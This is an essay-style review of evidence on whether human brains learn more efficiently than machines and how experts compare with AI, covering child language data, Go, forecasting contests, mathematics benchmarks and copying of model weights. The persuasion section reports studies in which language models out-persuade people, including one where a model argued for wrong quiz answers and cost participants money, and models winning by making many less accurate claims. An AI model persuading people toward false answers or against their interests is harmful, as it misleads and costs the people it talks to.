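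In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys they had raised without letting them see any faces did not develop the usual face areas, although they did develop areas that responded to hands. But in 2020, Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues asked people who had been blind from birth to feel 3D-printed faces, and found activity in about the same place where sighted people process faces. The location therefore can't depend on seeing faces. A plausible explanation is that inborn connections make one place particularly suitable for faces, and experience then develops it.

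Genes certainly set up part of the cortex's layout. Normal mice have a map of their whiskers in one part of the cortex. In 2001, Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of a signalling protein to the cortex of mouse embryos, and some of the mice grew a partial second map. Face blindness also remains a problem for the idea of a fully general cortex. Cannell points out that people often recover skills after a stroke by retraining other areas, but that makes it more puzzling that some people cannot retrain other areas to recognise faces, even over a lifetime.

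Researchers can now compare brain areas cell by cell. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues measured gene activity in cells from eight areas of the human cortex. Every area had the same 24 broad classes of cell, but in different proportions, and the main visual area had some specialised cells of its own. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sampled more than 3 million cells from about 100 places across the whole brain and sorted them into 461 groups. Cells were especially varied in the older regions beneath the cortex.

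These results fit Byrnes's division of the brain into a fairly uniform part that learns and older parts that supply inborn drives. But the same kinds of cell could run different algorithms, just as the same kinds of transistor make up a computer's processor and its memory. Artificial networks descend from a 1943 model in which a neuron is either on or off, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) suggests that the brain's much greater diversity could help improve AI.

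### What the genome has room for

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), compares the size of the genome with the number of connections in the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion chemical letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries 2 bits of information:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

This is about 750 megabytes. To specify the brain's wiring as a list, the genome would have to name the target of every synapse. It takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron from 86 billion, so 100 trillion synapses would need

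10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

The list would therefore be about 600,000 times too large for the genome. But a list of the roughly 7,000 synapses in the worm *C. elegans* would take about 60,000 bits, which would easily fit in its genome of 100 million letters.

Byrnes concludes from the small size of the human genome that the brain's algorithm must be fairly simple. But the genome is small only compared with a list of synapses. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8 per cent of it, which comes to about 60 megabytes, or 30,000 pages of text. Some of that builds the liver and the bones, but enough is left to describe hundreds of specialised mechanisms. A short rule can also specify a lot of wiring, for example that every cell of one type connects to nearby cells of another.

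Zador reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Byrnes. He notes that most animals rely heavily on inborn behaviour, such as a spider's web-spinning, because an animal that takes too long to learn may starve or be eaten first. The genome must therefore contain compressed instructions for useful circuits. In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues showed that such compression is possible for artificial networks by shrinking the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude. Some of the networks they rebuilt from the compressed version worked nearly as well as the originals before any further training. A genome too small to list the brain's connections could therefore still encode a lot of inborn ability.

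Human babies are helpless compared with foals, which can stand within hours, but they respond to some patterns from birth. In 1991, Mark Johnson and colleagues moved patterns in front of babies less than an hour old. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a pattern arranged like a face than one with the same features scrambled. They need little more than an inborn preference for a few blobs in the right places to do this. That preference could still help a general learner a great deal, because it makes a baby look at faces often enough to learn to tell them apart. Cannell allows for simple circuits like this, so the experiment does not count much against his view. A newborn that could already distinguish its relatives by sight would be much harder for him to explain.

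### How machines do with a child's supply of words

If people have a better learning method than machines, they should learn more from the same amount of data. According to figures in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a child has met 100 million words by age 13, and Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, trained on roughly 150,000 times as much language. But Llama 3 also learned law, chemistry and several languages, so the ratio exaggerates how much data a machine would need to match a teenager's command of language.

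A fairer comparison comes from BabyLM, a contest begun in 2023 in which researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the fourth contest would add a division for English, Dutch and Chinese.

The main grammar test, called BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some small models in the 2025 contest did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. But they did worse than both the large model and people on a broader set of tests that involved answering questions and drawing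 inferences. None of the entries in the 100-million-word division beat the organisers' best models, which were based on the previous year's winner.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives results from the 2026 tests for models trained on 100 million words. GPT-2 is the organisers' standard model, and the new model learns for itself how to divide words into pieces.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | New model |
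|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Applying known properties to new concepts | 50% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Keeping track of objects that move | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |
| Everyday physical actions | 37.5% | 36.6% | 40.0% |

Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who introduced BLiMP in 2020, found that individual people chose the intended sentence about 89 per cent of the time. The new model is therefore most of the way from guessing to human performance on grammar, but on the other tests it does little better than guessing. The smaller division shows the same pattern. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries as of 8 September 2026, which scored 67 to 73 per cent on grammar but only 36 to 41 per cent on physical actions.

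Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about children from the grammar scores. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to learn its grammar without inborn knowledge of how grammars work. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first contest that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, although not yet in a way that is plausible for a human mind. This result weakens Chomsky's argument, because the models have no inborn grammar.

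Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, are more sceptical. Contest entrants may train their models on the same text up to ten times, but a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of earlier contests defended repetition by arguing that people can go on learning from their memories. Animals do replay recent experiences during sleep, but nobody has shown that children replay everything they hear ten times. Bazin and colleagues also note that the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word division was trained without any speech to children. A test that uses pairs of sentences may also be too easy, because people can judge a single sentence without seeing an alternative.

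Small models also lack the ability, which Amodei emphasises in large ones, to pick up a new task from a few examples in a user's text. Charpentier and colleagues found that models in the contest could not do this reliably, and they cite earlier work suggesting that the necessary circuits form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children can learn from examples long before they have heard that much language.

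### Whether richer experience explains the difference

Language models may do poorly on moving objects and physical actions because they were trained only on text, whereas a child has seen thousands of things go into boxes and come out again. If so, the child's lead comes from richer experience through the senses and action, rather than from a better algorithm or from knowledge that evolution built in.

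Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2024. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy called Sam wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match the words people spoke in the video with what Sam was seeing. When the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A two-year-old does much better, but the video covered only about 1 per cent of Sam's waking hours, and the experiment doesn't show how the network would have done with the rest. It does show that a general network can learn the meanings of some words from a child's experience.

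Adding pictures has not helped models learn language in the BabyLM contests. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirms that models trained on pictures as well as text tend to do worse on tests of language alone. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared speech to children with Wikipedia as training text in English, French and German, and found that it gave no consistent advantage. But these experiments use captioned photographs and transcripts, which leave out most of what happens when a parent hands a child a ball and says its name.

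Blind children provide a more natural test. They usually learn to talk at close to the normal rate, which suggests that sight is not what makes children so much better at learning language. But they still touch things, move around and take part in conversations, so other kinds of experience could be essential.

The importance of action is easier to see in animals. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked while the other rode in a basket that moved the same way, so both saw much the same things. The kitten that walked learned to judge depth and place its paws correctly, but the one in the basket did not. Watching video is more like riding in the basket, so even a complete recording of a childhood might leave out something a learner needs.

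### Separating starting knowledge from the algorithm

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much people rely on existing knowledge when they learn a new video game. They used a simple game with ladders, spikes and a princess, which most people finished in about two minutes. The researchers then changed the pictures so that players could no longer tell what the objects were or how they were likely to behave. The rules stayed the same, but people now took more than 20 minutes. The change had much less effect on a program that learned by trial and error, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects. Much of the human advantage in new games therefore comes from existing knowledge. Some of that knowledge comes from evolution and some from experience, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

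Researchers can separate the effects of genes and experience by studying newborn animals. Justin Wood and colleagues raised chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was one shape on a screen. The chicks learned to recognise it from new angles. In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what a chick would see as it moved around. An image network that started with random weights and trained on these recordings could solve the same recognition tasks as the chicks. The network learned this one ability without the chick's genes and with no more visual experience than the chick had. Raising human babies this way would be unethical, and recognising one object is far simpler than learning a language.

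Another approach is to give a network better starting knowledge without changing its learning method. In a 2025 study, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths trained a network on many small artificial languages until it reached starting weights from which it could learn a new one quickly. It could then learn patterns from very few examples, using the same step-by-step adjustment of weights as other networks. This supports Amodei's idea that evolution could account for much of the difference, but nobody knows whether the human genome supplies anything as helpful as those starting weights.

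A complete test would combine these methods. Researchers could record most of what a child sees, hears and does, and train a machine in a simulation where it could act as well as watch. If the machine kept up with the child, children's lead over current machines would come from their experience. If it fell behind but caught up when given better starting weights, the likely reason would be evolved knowledge. If neither change was enough, the best remaining explanation would be that children have a better learning algorithm. No one has done this for any substantial part of childhood.

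Byrnes thinks the algorithm is different, and cites a natural experiment. From the late 1970s, new schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together, and the children created a sign language with its own grammar, although nobody had taught them one. A language model that never saw grammatical text would not start producing it. The comparison shows that people do more than imitate, but it doesn't favour a general algorithm over inborn knowledge, since Pinker uses the same children as evidence of a language instinct. The children also had one another to talk to and many reasons to make themselves understood, while a model predicting text on its own has neither.

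### Whether computation can replace experience

Some recent studies support Sutskever's claim that language models generalise worse than people. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. It produced strange formulas that changed from one set of data to another, rather than Newton's law of gravity. It had apparently learned rules of thumb for predicting orbits. The model failed to find the underlying principle, but the comparison with people is harsh, because they watched the planets for thousands of years before Newton found it.

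Another 2025 study, by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that part of the problem is in how models store what they learn. A model trained on the statement that one person is another's mother may fail to answer who the mother's child is, though it often answers correctly when the statement is in its prompt. The researchers reduced the problem by having the model write out further conclusions from its training text and then training it on those too, which took more computation but no new facts.

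Computation can buy sample efficiency in a simpler way too, because a larger model usually learns more from the same text. We can estimate how much from a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It predicts a model's average error L from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

If D is 100 million, the last term is about 2.36, however large the model is. By this formula, a model with 100 million weights could match the total error of an infinitely large model trained on 100 million tokens by training on about four times as many. The estimate is rough because the researchers fitted the formula to models trained on far more data, and because the formula assumes that a model reads each text only once.

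Better use of repeated text can help further. In 2025, Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues asked how well a model could do with 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. They prevented it from memorising the text, made it larger and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that this would match their standard method with about a fifth of the data. The gain is useful but tiny compared with the ratio between Llama 3's training text and a child's. With these methods, more computation alone seems unlikely to make up most of the difference in language.

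The outlook for vision is better. Emin Orhan estimated in 2021 that a network would need about a million years of natural video to recognise objects as well as people do. In 2023, he repeated the exercise but let the network's size and the sharpness of the images grow along with the amount of video, and the estimate fell to 20,000 hours, or a little over two years. Both figures are extrapolations from much smaller experiments, and they differ so much that neither deserves much confidence. But the difference also shows that a machine can look very inefficient just because researchers tested a small version of it.

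In some video games, machines have already learned as quickly as people. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, a program that played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours. It equalled or beat the scores of human testers in at least half of them, although it started without the testers' knowledge of things like balls and walls. It learned a model of each game and used it to predict the results of possible moves, which took far more computation per second of play than earlier programs had used.

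Cannell and Byrnes both think the cortex learns by a general method, but they disagree about whether engineers already have a comparable one. Cannell has described transformers, the type of network in most language models, as almost exactly the kind of simple universal learner he had in mind in 2015. Byrnes thinks they use enormous amounts of data and computing power to make up for a missing idea. He predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never be able to found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If one did, he would be wrong about the limits of language models, but people might still have a learning method that needs far less data.

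## How human experts compare with machines and with the best possible performance

Experts who have practised for decades should come closer to the best possible performance than the volunteers in most psychology experiments. Chess is a good way to test this, because computers can play perfectly when only a few pieces are on the board.

### Perfect play in chess and draughts

A program solves these positions by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every arrangement of, for example, a king and queen against a king and rook, and marks the checkmates. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The program applies these rules until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. Tables made this way now cover every ending with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings.

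In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used such a table to defend with a rook against a queen, an ending that chess books describe as a win for the queen. Walter Browne, a grandmaster who had won the US championship several times, bet that he could win within 50 moves, though perfect play would have taken only 31. Browne failed, studied the ending, and captured the rook on the 50th move of his second attempt. For more than a century, experts thought that a knight could often hold out against two bishops, but in 1983 Thompson's tables showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves.

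Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used the tables in 2016 to find errors in a very large collection of games by amateurs and grandmasters. They counted a move as an error if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The share of available moves that were errors predicted whether a player would make one much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock did. In some types of position, stronger players made more errors than weaker ones.

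People have done better at draughts. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years. He must have been close to perfect play, although he may have made errors that his opponents failed to exploit.

### What machines revealed about Go

Nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board, so we can only compare players with one another. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The next year, David Silver and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. For each position, its network gave every possible move a probability and estimated who would win. A search program used these estimates to look ahead and usually found better moves than the network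 had suggested. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and training adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

People have played Go for at least 2,500 years, and for several centuries some have done so full-time. They have learned something about good play, since AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play. But it later dropped some of these in favour of sequences that people had not used.

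Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) measured how professional Go players responded to AlphaGo. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each of 5.8 million moves, from games played between 1950 and 2021, had reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves had barely changed in the decades before AlphaGo. It then rose clearly, and players tried more new moves. They may have memorised some of the programs' openings, so the rise doesn't prove that they understand the game more deeply. But players with the same kind of brain did better once they had better examples to learn from. The long plateau before 2016 was therefore not the limit of human ability, let alone the best possible play, even though professionals had fame and money to gain from any improvement.

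The strongest Go programs usually play far better than people, but they too fall short of perfect play and make mistakes that a person can exploit. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs, and found that KataGo misjudged large ring-shaped groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and in 2023, without a computer's help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

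Go may also be a test that favors machines. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because the rules are exact and every game has a clear winner. Neither a diplomat nor a machine can replay a negotiation millions of times.

### Whether the future is too uncertain for intelligence to help

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, quoted in Sotala (2016), *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, argues that limits on prediction also limit intelligence. Small errors in what we know about the present grow as we predict further ahead, and so do errors from simplifying the world to model it. Past a certain point, these errors overwhelm the prediction. Exact simulation would avoid the simplifications, but the computation it requires grows exponentially. Since good decisions depend on predicting their results, Lawrence concludes that there is a limit to how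 good decisions can be.

A simple example shows why more effort buys so little. Suppose an error doubles every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error is about 1,000 times as large as it was at the start. That takes ten doublings, so the forecast is useful for 20 days. If someone makes the first measurement ten times as accurate, the error needs only 3.3 more doublings to become as large as before:

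log₂ 10 × 2 days ≈ 6.6 days

Ten times the accuracy therefore adds less than a week. Real weather is less forgiving, because errors in small details grow faster still.

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying experts' mistakes, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters' good intuitions, tried to settle when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They agreed that what the expert can observe must have a stable relationship to what happens next, and that the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well, but predicting the price of a single share doesn't. An activity can meet them and still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good play reliably improves a player's chances but doesn't guarantee winning any particular hand.

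These conditions fit an earlier list by James Shanteau, which Sotala reproduces. It includes weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters among the professionals who perform well, and court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, while intelligence analysts may face a different kind of problem every week and never find out whether they were right.

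Kahneman and Klein thought that long-term political forecasting was impossible. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had followed experts' forecasts for 15 years and found that they did no better than people who read the newspapers. Kahneman and Klein also pointed out that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. This is a good argument that forecasting decades ahead is impossible, since no one could have had the necessary information. Tetlock's result is weaker evidence, because experts who get little feedback would fail to improve even if the events were predictable. The history of Go shows that a whole profession can remain well below the best possible performance without knowing it.

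Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that nobody has shown that people are close to those limits. His main evidence is Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers gave probabilities for events such as whether Greece would remain in the European Union. The best of them, known as superforecasters, did better than professional analysts who had access to classified information.

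The project used Brier scores, in which lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

2(p − o)²

A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other volunteers 0.37. By the end of the second, superforecasters had reached 0.07, though some of this improvement may come from easier questions, since the questions changed from year to year. According to Sotala, superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days before an event than other volunteers were at 100 days.

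These scores also tell us something about the ceiling. Suppose an event really has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and nobody can know more than that. The best possible forecast is 70 per cent, and its average score is

0.7 × 2(0.3)² + 0.3 × 2(0.7)² = 0.42

An average of 0.07 is possible only if most of the events were much more predictable than this. The superforecasters therefore showed that a score at least that good was possible despite the uncertainty, when most volunteers were far from it. How much better anyone could do is still unknown.

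Sotala adds that an expert's way of seeing a problem is in a sense optimal, because it picks out the smallest set of clues needed to act well. AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of the standard corner sequences in Go supports this. But the program also dropped some of these sequences, which suggests that experts often settle for clues that are good but not optimal.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

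In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude to whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning program, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*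 (2026) reports that on 20 August, about two weeks before the contest ended, the leading program had a score of 660.6 and the best person had 620.6.

A lead of 6 per cent in one contest could easily be luck. In the spring Cup, people had taken the first two places and an AI the third, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls a statistical dead heat. The people who enter are also not necessarily the best human forecasters. *Telling the Future*, whose writer works with the company behind the AI that came third in spring, compares such results to exhibition matches.

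Metaculus runs a stricter test, which sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten programs that did best on a separate set of questions. The professionals' forecasts stay hidden so that the programs can't copy them. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The score then compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

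100 × ln(programs' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Programs' average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the programs typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3 per cent. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI could overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027, and the programs are improving at least as fast as that projection implied.

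The spring test had 99 questions, and its margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. Metaculus notes that the professionals won on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the programs' wins were larger. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, finds no significant difference between the teams in the summer either. But individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every program in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer.

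Another test, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best language model on the test had an error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, on a version of the Brier score in which always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. But some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. A program that has seen the price can score well with little forecasting skill by staying close to it. *The copier line* checked 423,396 forecasts on these market questions and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, while none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

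Profits from betting against the market would be more impressive. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had gained 6 per cent since June on bets worth $100,000, and that a developer at another company had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. A gain of 6 per cent in a few months proves little. The developer's gain is hard to dismiss, but it was the sixth-best return in the history of the betting site Kalshi, and when many people place risky bets, some of the most successful will have been lucky.

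### Whether machines will pull ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, and so far it has only matched them. They could also point out that many of the questions were not about geopolitics, and that the Cup covers only four months. AI also seems weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did much worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts its writer spoke to thought the best superforecasters were still ahead.

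We would expect machines to draw level with human experts if the experts were already near the best possible performance, but also, for a short time, if machines were improving steadily and about to overtake them. We can't tell which is happening from scores that compare two teams, partly because professionals use AI for their own research and may be improving too.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* presents both sides of whether forecasting can get much better. Daniel Reeves thinks it is already near its limit. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports results and 6 per cent for films' box-office takings. If thousands of people with money at stake can hardly improve on a simple formula, he suggests, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

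Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70 per cent. He replies that the 3 per cent is larger than it looks. A model that uses only which team is playing at home improves by 0.8 percentage points when it also uses both teams' records of wins and losses, and the market improves on that by another 0.4. So the market adds half as much as information about how good the teams are. He also argues that sport is a poor example because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results uncertain, while wars and elections have no such rules. His objections weaken Reeves's evidence for a nearby ceiling, but they don't show how high the ceiling is.

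Machines have one advantage that bears on Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A company can give its program only the information available before some past event, see what it predicts, change the program's instructions and try again on the same question. A human analyst who knows what happened can't forget it. A program can therefore get quick feedback on thousands of questions in a field where people get very little. This method works only if the underlying model did not learn the outcome in training, and it can't create feedback on events that happen once a century.

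### Debate champions and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion goes further against Narayanan and Kapoor. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Most earlier studies had not compared AI with trained persuaders.

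But a donor may be pleased to have given to a good cause, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer to testing that. People took a quiz that paid bonuses for accuracy, while a partner tried to persuade them to choose particular answers, some of them wrong. The partner was either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus by succeeding. People went along with the model about 68 per cent of the time and with the human partner about 60 per cent. When the model argued for wrong answers, people's scores fell, which cost them money. However, the human persuaders had no special training, and a few pence on a quiz is very different from someone's savings or vote.

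Machines may persuade better than people because they present more information. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models made the most factual claims per conversation and also tended to be less accurate. No debater can recall and type facts at that rate. If this is the main reason, the machines' advantage comes from speed and memory, and it may shrink as listeners learn to distrust long strings of claims. Nobody knows how persuasive the best possible speaker would be, since some people will not change their minds whatever they hear.

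### Mathematics and the checking of proofs

In mathematics, experts can often agree on whether an answer is right, even if finding it takes years. The research organisation Epoch AI built the FrontierMath test from problems with definite answers that a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch introduced that level in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems.

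The corrections matter because Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems, which shows how easily specialists make mistakes even when they write the questions. A nearly perfect score is close to the most the test can measure, but mathematics includes harder problems. The score also depends only on the final answer, so a model can pass without a complete proof.

Open problems allow a better comparison with the best people, since nobody has solved them. Genewein and colleagues list several solutions credited to AI systems in 2026, though these are still claims. One is a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. AI systems have also produced arguments against the exponential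 time hypothesis, a widely held belief that certain logic puzzles will always take enormous amounts of computation.

These claims are not equally well supported. The proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Such a check makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. Genewein and colleagues call the arguments against the exponential time hypothesis only "candidate" refutations. OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts at once, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Specialists may need months or years to review these.

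If even a few of the proofs hold up, human mathematicians had left solvable problems unsolved, which is hardly surprising, since they solve old problems every year. The speed is more informative. Lean helps to explain it, because a machine that can check its own proofs gets quick, clear feedback, as AlphaGo Zero did from winning and losing. The machine has no such check on whether a theorem is interesting or a new definition is useful, so it may improve more slowly at judging these.

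### One person, a person with tools or an organisation

Whether a machine has surpassed people depends on which people we compare it with. In 2025, Epoch AI invited about 40 mathematicians and students to work on 23 FrontierMath problems in eight teams for four and a half hours. OpenAI's o4-mini model solved about 22 per cent of the problems, slightly more than the average team, which solved 19 per cent. But the teams together solved 35 per cent, counting every problem that at least one of them solved.

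Genewein and colleagues set the highest standard, reserving the term "superintelligence" for systems that are more capable than large organisations of people across a very wide range of tasks. An organisation can divide up its work, keep records and employ a specialist for each problem, so a machine could beat every individual expert and still fall short of this standard. In some tasks, though, organisations have no such advantage over an individual expert. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves.

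Adding members doesn't always help teams of machines either. The ten best programs in Metaculus's summer test scored −0.26 against the professionals, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 programs scored −12.08. The weaker programs made the forecast less accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with people who have tools, because that is how people really work. This is reasonable if the tools are simple. But if the tool is the AI itself, a person who always accepts its answer can never do worse than the AI, so the prediction becomes almost impossible to disprove. In practice, people using AI often do worse than the AI alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve performance when the person was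 better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better, probably because people overruled the AI at the wrong times.

Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and can take up to a week. FutureSearch's program takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Even if both are equally accurate and neither can get much better, the price of one forecast from the superforecasters would buy thousands from the program.

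## What software can do that a brain cannot

FutureSearch's program costs a few dollars per forecast because it is software, and it would cost the same if it forecast no better than people do. Software has several other advantages that don't depend on learning or reasoning better than a person. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives an early systematic list, including faster and larger hardware, the ability to rewrite parts of a mind, and kinds of cooperation that people can't match, such as copying a skilled worker. It also lists human handicaps, like biased reasoning, that a machine might not share.

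Genewein and colleagues give a more recent list of six advantages: fast input and output, fast processing, a large memory, the ability to move between machines, exact copying, and shared experience. All six grow with computing power, so the researchers expect the difference between machines and people to widen as computers improve.

### Copying a trained model

Everything a language model learned in training is stored in its weights, which are numbers in a file. A trillion one-byte weights take up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in 80 seconds. The copy has everything the original learned. People can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, so training another chemist takes years.

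Suppose it costs T to train a worker and r to keep one running for a year. For N workers, the first year costs

people: N × T + N × r

copies of a model: T + N × r

Sotala quotes an estimate that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. At the midpoint of $234,000, raising 10,000 people costs $2.34 billion, not counting public schooling or university. If a model cost $1 billion to train, the training would cost $100,000 per copy for 10,000 copies and $1,000 per copy for a million. Above about 4,300 copies, training the model costs less per worker than raising a child.

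Copying can therefore make up for slow learning. If a model needs 10,000 times as much training as a person, its owner can train it once and run 10,000 copies, so the training per copy is no more than a person needs. The ability to learn from little data, as children do, would still be valuable for knowledge that only a few workers use, such as the unwritten habits of one small firm, because the owner can't spread that training over many copies.

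The copies don't need separate weights, because a server can use one set to process many texts at once. So an "agent", a model that works through a task in many steps, often consists of little more than its own text and some stored intermediate results. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an owner can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully developed copy of the newest version, while a human replacement takes nine months just to be born.

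### Memory and saved states

A person reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours to finish a 100,000-word book. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can process several books in seconds. Some models accept a million tokens at a time and can refer back to any part of that text as they work, whereas a person's working memory holds only a few items.

But a model may hold a text without using it well. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues tested models on questions whose answers they placed at different points in a long input. The models often found the answer when it was near the beginning or end but did worse when it was in the middle. Newer models are better at this, but the length of text a model accepts is still a poor guide to how much of it the model can reason about.

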